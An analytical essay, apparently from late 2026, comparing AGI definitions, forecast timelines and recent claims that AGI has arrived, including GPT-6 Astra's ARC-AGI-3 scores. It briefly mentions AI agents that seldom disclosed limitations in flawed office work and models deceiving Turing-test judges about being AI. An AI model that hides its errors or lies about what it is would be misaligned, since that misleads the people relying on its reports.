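- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "the cat didn't fit in the box because it was too small"
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
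- learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

The harder question drops the word "weakly". This time the system has to:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can also send images and audio
- control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, at one-eighth scale, from written instructions
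- answer exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology, with at least 75% right in every subject and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview, with one attempt at each

Neither question matches a tier. The weak one covers conversation and exams, plus a video game that has little to do with office work. The general one combines the conversational tier with a single task from the physical tier and mostly leaves out the computer tier. None of its conditions involves days of work, a colleague who changes the plan or a payment that fails. A system could meet the conditions of both questions and still do bookkeeping badly, and an AI that could do every desk job wouldn't count as "general" if it couldn't assemble the car.

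### Which conditions AI systems have met

| Question | Condition | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Short Turing test | Models have passed similar tests |
| Weak | Winograd schemas | Met |
| Weak | SAT mathematics | Score met, training-data limit doubtful |
| Weak | Montezuma's Revenge | No well-known result within 100 hours |
| General | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | No well-known pass |
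| General | Model car | No well-known demonstration |
| General | Expert questions | Average met, minimum uncertain |
| General | Programming problems | Very likely within reach |

Jones and Bergen's results, in which judges mistook models for people after 5 and 15 minutes, are close to what the short Turing test requires. In 2023, OpenAI reported an SAT score of 700 out of 800 for GPT-4, above the 600 or so that the SAT condition requires. But a model trained on much of the internet was probably trained on more than ten SAT exams, and developers seldom disclose their training data. If the condition's limit on SAT exams in the training data is applied strictly, it could exclude every leading model, regardless of score.

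Specialized programs beat Montezuma's Revenge years ago, but only after far more than 100 hours of practice. Today's general models may well do it with less practice if someone sets up the trial.

The best models average above 90% on the exam questions, but some of the official answers are wrong, especially in virology. A model could miss the 75% minimum in that subject by giving correct answers that are marked wrong. Current models write much harder code than the programming problems require, but developers now prefer to report scores on newer tests.

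### How the medians moved

The table shows the community's medians at four times.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | February 7, 2027 | not available | not available |
| End of October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 | 68 months |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 | 56 months |
| July to October 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 | 38 months |

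The last row comes from a copy of Metaculus dated October 26, 2026, but the figures may be up to three months older.

From October 2025 to the last row, the gap between the two medians shrank by 30 months, or 44%, almost entirely because the harder question's median moved 31 months earlier. The weak question's median moved by only six weeks. Forecasters still disagree a lot about general AI, the harder question, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036.

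According to Metaculus, the expected date for the weak question moved more than 16 months later between June 2025 and June 2026, even though AI improved quickly in that period. It then moved almost ten months earlier. The Decoder had previously reported a median forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the community had predicted in early 2020, but that month passed without a system that settled the question.

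Another Metaculus question is how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the late-2026 median was 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a general AI that can build a model car. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because medians don't add exactly and 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But probably few forecasters expect a superintelligence to go most of a year without being able to build a model car. More likely, they were thinking about somewhat different things when they answered each question.

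### Why such dates mislead

A question with several conditions can't resolve until a system meets the hardest one. If four independent conditions are each 80% likely to be met by a certain date, the chance that all four are met by then is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Someone who checks the conditions one at a time may miss that the whole set is less likely than not to be met.

The effect on a median date can be large. Suppose that each condition has the same chance of coming true in every year that it hasn't yet, with a median wait of *m* years. The chance that all four have come true after *t* years is

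(1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*))⁴.

The probability that all four conditions have been met reaches 50% at about *t* = 2.65*m*, where *m* is the median wait for each condition. If each median is three years, the median wait for all four is about eight years.

Real conditions aren't independent, because a better model is likely to be better at several of them. If all four always came true or failed together, their joint chance in the first example would be 80%. If at most one could fail, it would be 20%. For Metaculus's questions, the joint chance is probably between 41% and 80%, since progress in language models helps with conversation, exams and code, and less directly with the model car.

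Metaculus also has a forecast for something close to the first condition of the general question. In October 2025, the median date for a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test" was May 2029, four years before the median for general AI. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, a question about Kurzweil and Kapor's wager, lists that date beside Barnett (2020). Forecasters gave an 85% chance that the answer to the wager question would be yes.

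If the median forecast for one long Turing test is May 2029, the chance of a pass before 2030 should be only a little above 50%. Forecasters gave the wager's version 85%, possibly because it has a deadline, a committee and $20,000 at stake, so somebody has a reason to hold the test.

Most tests have no such sponsor. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, so no AI can win its silver medal now. Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* as "Ambiguous". The weak question asks only for a test of that type, so another test could replace the Loebner Prize, but someone would have to organize it and Metaculus would have to accept the result. A company whose model could pass may see little benefit in paying people to judge it, or in proving that the model is good at lying about being an AI.

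This probably explains part of the odd movement in forecasts for the weak question. As models improved, the remaining uncertainty was more about whether anyone would run the test than about what the models could do. Each month without a test rules out the earliest dates and moves the median later, even if the models keep improving.

The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its nine predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, as Jason Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"). The report grades its own predictions each year, and it counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Its rule is that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, not just the easiest. The rule is a good one, but it can't be applied to "AGI 2027" because that prediction has no conditions.

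### Forecasts for cognitive and desk work

In December 2025, Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, meaning AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. According to The Decoder, he expected full AGI three to six years after that, which would be roughly 2031 to 2034.

Hassabis uses a definition closer to Legg's full AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year he had said three to five years, although outlets disagree about his past forecasts. If he and Legg mean the same thing, Hassabis is now more optimistic than Legg was in December 2025.

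Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test is narrow in scope, since Einstein used pen and paper and the system wouldn't need a browser or a robot, but it requires a very high level of performance. A familiar drawback is that someone would have to train a powerful model on very old text to run it.

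The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will outperform humans in a single profession, AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most optimistic member, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

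They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI research happens mostly at a computer, so this milestone belongs to the second tier, but it covers only a small part of that tier. An AI could be the best researcher in the world and still not be much use for organizing a product launch.

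The slowest recent forecast for this scope comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave them a strict definition. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

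The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote the 2050 date without that condition. Once you include the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the late 2050s.

The panel answered in April and May 2026, and another of its forecasts already looks slow. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

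Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when they said something would take six months, assuming six to 18 months would have worked well.

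That is a reason to discount the 2050 forecast somewhat and to take Legg and Hassabis more seriously than their commercial interests would suggest. It is weaker evidence about dates decades away, because being right about benchmark scores over 18 months doesn't show that someone knows when the last few occupations will be automated.

### Tasks and occupations in the 2023 survey

For years, the standard source on what AI researchers expected was a series of surveys by the group AI Impacts. In the fall of 2023, it asked people who had recently published at leading AI conferences about two similar-sounding milestones. The first was when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second was when machines could fully automate every *occupation*. Both include physical work and depend on when automation becomes feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

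Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The definitions of these milestones hardly differ, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. There is no good reason for the second milestone to take 69 years longer, so Futures of Intelligence (2026) isn't quite right to call the gap "produced by definitional choice alone".

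The wording seems to have changed what people pictured. "Tasks" may bring to mind things a computer could plausibly learn, while "occupations" may bring to mind surgeons and priests. Researchers gave these forecasts before computer-use agents worked well, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest. They still show that a change in wording can move a forecast by decades even when the tier stays the same.

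Erdil's forecasts from November 2026 separate easy physical work from the rest much more clearly. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI in 2027 to control robots that do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would be a big improvement in about a year, since Figure's robots took more than five minutes to fold four towels in September. His median forecast for full automation, when machines can do everything people do, is 2040, more than a decade later. Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, expects superintelligence in 2027.

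### AI that could survive without people

Cotra proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone that people couldn't water down. AI systems would meet it if they could keep running and making more copies of themselves indefinitely, even if every human died tomorrow. They would have to maintain the power plants, mine the quartz, make the chips and repair the robots that do all this. In an essay from January 2026, Cotra wrote that this might be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

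The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that is much too early. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, he puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. He and Cotra disagree mainly about robots.

Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do, as it did with self-driving cars. Better AI would then quickly make existing robots useful, and the remaining question would be how many exist. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth buying. He grants that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do a lot, perhaps after people redesign machines with bigger knobs.

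They also disagree about the last small part of each job. Lee expects companies to use specialized robots for 95% to 99% of the work and hire people for the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine that is bolted to the floor. A company can do very well that way even if it always depends on people. He suspects that tens of millions of people would still have to crawl through narrow spaces and climb telephone poles. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks at about the same time, much as language models learned to write essays, write code and answer history questions at about the same time.

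Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of that work by then because it is so profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

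Lee's examples are more persuasive about ordinary businesses than about chip factories, where demand is enormous and buyers can afford expensive robots. Six years before the interview, he saw delivery robots that worked fine and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Self-sufficiency, however, requires every link in the supply chain to work, including ones like quartz mining that nobody is in a hurry to automate. There are thousands of these links, so Cotra's ten-year timeline looks hard to achieve unless general-purpose robots handle most of them at once. Cotra also allows for another route, in which superintelligent systems invent tiny self-copying machines and don't need humanoid robots.

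### One working system or millions of affordable ones

Self-sufficiency depends on both what AI can do and how widely people have deployed it. An AI might be able to run a power plant while humans still choose to run it themselves. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of the milestone, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate within a couple of years of being able to.

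Most other forecasts concern the first system that works. Metaculus asks when somebody will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" one, and a single robot that assembled one car would meet that condition. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, an essay from 2023, contrasts this with a paper that set its threshold at human-level robots available in large numbers for less than $25 an hour. The first working robot could exist many years before that threshold is met.

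Cost is part of the delay. In the essay, an AI worker that costs $1,000 an hour is a laboratory curiosity, while one that costs $1 an hour transforms the economy. The essay estimates that algorithms were doubling in efficiency every nine months and that chips gave 27% more computation per dollar each year. Together, these gains would cut the cost of a given ability tenfold about every two years, so it would take about six years to fall from $1,000 to $1. The rates are from 2023, and the calculation covers only computing costs.

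Robots take longer because somebody has to manufacture them. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype with all the abilities of a human body and 100 million to a billion affordable ones. If factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled output every year, the total would pass 100 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th, both within that range. People who argue that remote-work AI leads quickly to robots would say that such an AI could speed this up.

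Forecasts about jobs also suggest slow adoption. In late 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was that 39.7% of Americans would have a job five years after AGI arrives, compared with roughly 60% who have had one in recent years. Only 28 people had answered, so this is weak evidence. But the forecast implies that about two-thirds of today's employment would remain after five years of AGI, which makes sense only if AGI is widely deployed long after it is first built.

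### The forecasts side by side

Forecasts for the same tier can differ more than forecasts for different tiers. Legg and the expert panel both leave out physical work, but Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, while the panel's median is 2050. That 22-year gap is much larger than the three years between Metaculus's two medians, even though only one of the Metaculus questions requires a robot. Legg and the panel also set different standards. Legg's minimal AGI has to do what most people can do, while the panel's definition requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every desk occupation, at a limited price.

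The dates in the table are medians unless it gives a probability or range. The forecasts for cognitive tasks fit the computer tier best, though neither Legg nor Hassabis mentions computers in the definition.

| Forecaster | Tier | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak question (late 2026) | Conversational, plus exams and a game | One system meets four conditions | September 2027 |
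| Metaculus, general question (late 2026) | Conversational, plus one physical task | One system meets four conditions | November 2030 |
| Legg, minimal AGI (December 2025) | Roughly computer | Cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Legg, full AGI (December 2025) | Roughly computer | Full range of human cognition | 3 to 6 years after minimal AGI |
| Hassabis (October 2026) | Roughly computer | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 to 2029 |
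| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Part of computer | Better than the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Expert panel (spring 2026) | Computer | Beats 90th-percentile professionals at up to five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, tasks (2023) | Physical | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations (2023) | Physical | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
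| Erdil (November 2026) | Physical | Full automation | 2040 |
| Cotra (January 2026) | Physical, with mass deployment | AI survives and grows without people | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| Timothy B. Lee | Physical, with mass deployment | AI survives and grows without people | About 50 years away |

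## Claims that AGI has arrived, and the tier each refers to

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within days, OpenAI's president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had both linked the model to the arrival of AGI. Four academics had made a similar claim in *Nature* in February, on quite different grounds.

### Brockman and Huang

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters before the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He added that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model, according to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes him on whether Astra might mark AGI's arrival: "I think it might be about this model." In The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says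 AGI has arrived* (2026), he goes further, saying "I think we're there", but leaves readers to decide whether they consider Astra to be AGI.

Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the next one. The claim that an era has begun is hard to disprove when its start is so unclear. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls it a historical claim rather than a measurement.

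It wasn't quite an official claim either. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and didn't use the term "AGI". Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

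Still, Brockman fairly clearly had the computer-use tier in mind. He told reporters that computer use was a particularly important part of what was new. He told Stratechery that in November 2015 the founders had pictured an AI that sees the screen, uses the keyboard and mouse, and can therefore help with any task. Until recently, developers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI to use, and many programs had no way to connect. Brockman thinks an AI that can operate any screen removes that limit.

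This claim concerns the computer-use tier, mainly how much software an agent can access. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which suggests that an agent able to open any program can still fail to finish much of the work in it.

On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." In the rest of the post, he congratulates OpenAI, names the Nvidia chips that trained Astra and promises 400,000 more. Fox Business quotes the full post in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

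The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang's post replied to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia's financial interest doesn't make Huang's claim false, but his post gives readers no argument to weigh against that interest.

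Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March (Kahn, 2026), when he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). Fox Business reports that he and Nvidia have also defined AGI as top-tier scores on professional exams. That standard belongs to the conversational tier, and models were passing the bar exam in 2023. Astra wasn't the turning point by that standard, and Huang hasn't explained what other standard he might have meant.

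AGI Society found that neither man's statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI does have definitions, including the one in its charter and a looser one, systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, questioned the looser one in Information Age: "Which humans? Smarter at what?" The charter's definition refers to something measurable, economically valuable work, but according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of such work was missing from the launch.

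### Astra and the older tests

On September 10, AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with the tests of AGI that researchers have proposed over the decades. None of these tests is generally accepted. The evidence for Astra comes in three grades.

Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. With tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. It also has scores for computer use, programming and the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

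For other tests, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the review relies on earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. This test may have become too easy. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary, says that nobody has a detailed account of how language models acquired their abilities, so almost anything a model writes could arguably pass.

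Astra has no direct results on the remaining proposals. AGI Society draws on a list that includes Wozniak's coffee test, the robot student and Nilsson's employment test.

The review also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' work. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger internal model, so it is evidence of what OpenAI can build but does not support a claim that Astra is general.

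### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The most striking result at the launch was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. Brockman declared the benchmark "saturated" that day, but the score under the foundation's standard setup was 62.7%.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The games don't require specialized knowledge, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the aim is to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

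The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. A game involves many separate requests to the model:

- In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its hidden reasoning from earlier requests is gone.
- The "provider adapter" preserves that hidden reasoning between requests, using OpenAI's own tools, and condenses the history when it gets long.

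Using the standard harness instead of the adapter is a bit like playing chess with amnesia and a notebook instead of playing normally. In the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none". The adapter also cut token use by about half in games that Astra solved both ways.

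The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. For comparing Astra with people, the 99.9% score seems fairer, since human players can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. That condition is demanding, but it does test a useful skill, which is deciding what to write down.

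Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its human baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed a level. With the adapter, Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions on average. This result is impressive because excluding people who never finished a level makes the baseline harder to beat. However, the comparison counts only experience inside the game, not the enormous amount of training beforehand.

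Astra's best run cost $18,817. At the rates ARC Prize paid its human players, that would have covered more than 1,000 attempts at a game.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The test also covers only puzzles on a screen, whereas ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers "any skill", which presumably includes physical skills such as plumbing. A high score is therefore good evidence of fast learning within a small part of the computer tier.

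Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, raised a similar objection, telling Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, since even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra got a few of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong two months later.

### The case in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues made their claim seven months before Astra's release, and they were much clearer than Brockman or Huang about what would count as evidence.

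They don't propose a single test. As Erika Johnson of their university summarizes it, they set out three levels of increasingly demanding evidence:

1. **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, problem-solving at the level of a doctorate in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

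They conclude that the best models meet the first two. They argue that the third isn't necessary, because hardly any humans reach it and we still call humans intelligent. For the same reason, they don't think a general intelligence has to be perfect, know everything or work like a brain.

They don't require a body, as the example of Hawking was meant to show, or autonomy. In a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous, they compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gives accurate answers but only when asked. Their claim therefore refers to the conversational tier.

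Chen and colleagues also think slow learning doesn't disqualify a system from being an AGI, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. ARC Prize takes almost the opposite view. It defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so the faster learner is the more intelligent of the two players, even if they always draw. Chen and colleagues could therefore consider a model trained on most of the internet an AGI while ARC Prize considers it well short of one, even if both agree on what it can do.

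### Published replies

The longest reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, in which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their response in *Nature*. They make three main arguments.

The first argument is that high benchmark scores don't show general intelligence. Developers can train models on the test or on very similar data, and the models may then do worse in real settings that differ only slightly. This is a strong argument against treating the olympiad medals as evidence of general intelligence. It is weaker against ARC-AGI-3, where the scored games were not public and models had to work out each one from scratch.

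The second is that similar behavior can come from very different processes. In one experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. They often reached the same verdicts, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still gave confident answers. That difference would matter to employers as well as philosophers. Artificial Analysis found something similar in office work, where agents seldom mentioned any limitation in work that contained mistakes.

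The third is that people who claim AGI has arrived have changed its meaning. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that some people later tried to redefine it in economic terms. Their history is doubtful. Gubrud already had industrial and military work in mind in 1997, so the practical meaning is at least as old as the one they defend.

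Parts of the reply have also dated quickly. It plays down AI's mathematical results as quick recombinations of known techniques, sometimes on problems that stayed open only because they were obscure. That explanation doesn't fit Navier–Stokes, which is a famous problem. Its criticism that models struggle with long tasks has held up better, as the results on OSWorld 2.0 show.

In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to judging people and machines by the same outward signs. We don't fully understand how human minds work, so intelligence is our best explanation for people's clever behavior. We have a better explanation for a language model's behavior, because engineers built it to predict the next piece of text. Vannacci would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain what it does.

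No working machine could meet this condition, because a computer's mechanism accounts in some sense for everything it does. The same reasoning would imply that people stop being intelligent once neuroscientists finish explaining the brain.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in a comment on Daily Nous that a large enough table of stored replies could in principle pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. How a system produces its answers is therefore relevant evidence, just as a shopper who learns that someone has been selling convincing fake fruit should look more closely at the fruit.

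Maudlin's example shows that behavior can't *define* intelligence. But the tiers classify systems by the tasks they can do, so these objections about whether a system really thinks don't apply to them. If a table of stored replies somehow did a firm's accounts correctly for a year, it would count as having done them, whether or not it could think.

### A stricter standard and a looser one

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a test that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had proposed. According to AGI Society, the test consists of ten very different tasks, and an AI that can do at least eight would provide strong evidence of generality.

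Some of the tasks sound modest, such as following the plot of a new film or learning an unfamiliar video game within a few hours. Others are professional, such as writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs or converting written mathematical proofs into a form software can check. Three require exceptional work with little or no human help: Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries.

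A system that did the other seven tasks would still need to do one of those three to pass, and very few people ever achieve any of them. Probably no human could pass. The test also requires reliability, which the *Nature* commentary doesn't, and none of the tasks requires a body.

Astra has encouraging results on at least two of the ten tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the video game task, and formalizing the Navier–Stokes proof is an example of the mathematical task, though the test requires a system to handle any proof. Judges would have to decide whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar, and they often disagree about screenplays written by people.

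The consultancy Forrester used a much less demanding definition of AGI in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Forrester expects AGI to come in four stages. The first, "competent AGI", works within a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days and identifies gaps in its own knowledge.

This is a sensible description of a useful agent, but "a specific domain" removes most of the generality and "close supervision" most of the autonomy. A good bookkeeping agent that could do nothing else would qualify.

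### What each claim amounts to

The table also includes Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim. The last row is a proposed standard, not a claim that AGI has arrived. Where a speaker didn't name a tier, the tier listed is inferred from their evidence.

| Claim or standard | Tier | Performance threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Conversational | None, since a clumsy system can be general | Models attempt tasks nobody trained them to do |
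| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Conversational | As capable as individual people, with some expert performance | Turing tests, olympiads, doctorate-level problems |
| Huang, March 2026 | Probably computer | Not stated | Popularity of AI agents |
| Brockman, September 2026 | Computer | Not stated | Computer use, ARC-AGI-3 |
| Huang, September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Astra's release |
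| Forrester, after Astra's release | Part of computer | Competent in one domain, under close supervision | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Marcus and Brundage's test | Conversational and computer | Eight of ten tasks, at least one at prize-winning level | No well-known pass |

Chen and colleagues have the best-supported claim, partly because it requires the least capability. Models converse like people and solve expert problems, and the remaining dispute is mostly about whether that counts as AGI. Brockman's bolder claim has weaker support because agents still fail many long computer tasks.

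Nobody in the table claims the physical tier, so LeCun's complaint about robots doesn't contradict any of these claims.

### When the word was worth money

Until April 2026, part of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on whether AGI had been achieved, so OpenAI couldn't have treated AGI as a spiritual concept. OpenAI paid Microsoft, a major shareholder, a share of its revenue. Under terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, those payments would continue until a panel of experts verified that AGI existed. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also last only until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

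OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict that AGI had arrived and Microsoft from a late one, which is presumably why the decision was left to a panel.

According to Willison (2026), Microsoft and OpenAI said on February 27, 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, were unchanged. On April 27 they replaced the arrangement, which ended the clause. OpenAI now pays Microsoft through 2030, at the same percentage as before and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI also said that Microsoft keeps a license to its models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.

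By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, declaring AGI had no effect under the contract. OpenAI no longer saves money by doing so, which removes one reason to be suspicious of him. But the panel is also gone, and the partner has lost a strong reason to demand proof.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says that vagueness about AGI matters more as AGI gets closer. When it seemed 30 years away, a three-year disagreement about where it began hardly affected anyone's plans. In early December 2026, Metaculus's latest median forecast was about nine months away for its weak AGI question and almost four years away for its general one, so the forecast wait was about five times as long under the general definition. Someone deciding whether to train as a paralegal or a plumber would want to know which tier a headline about AGI referred to.
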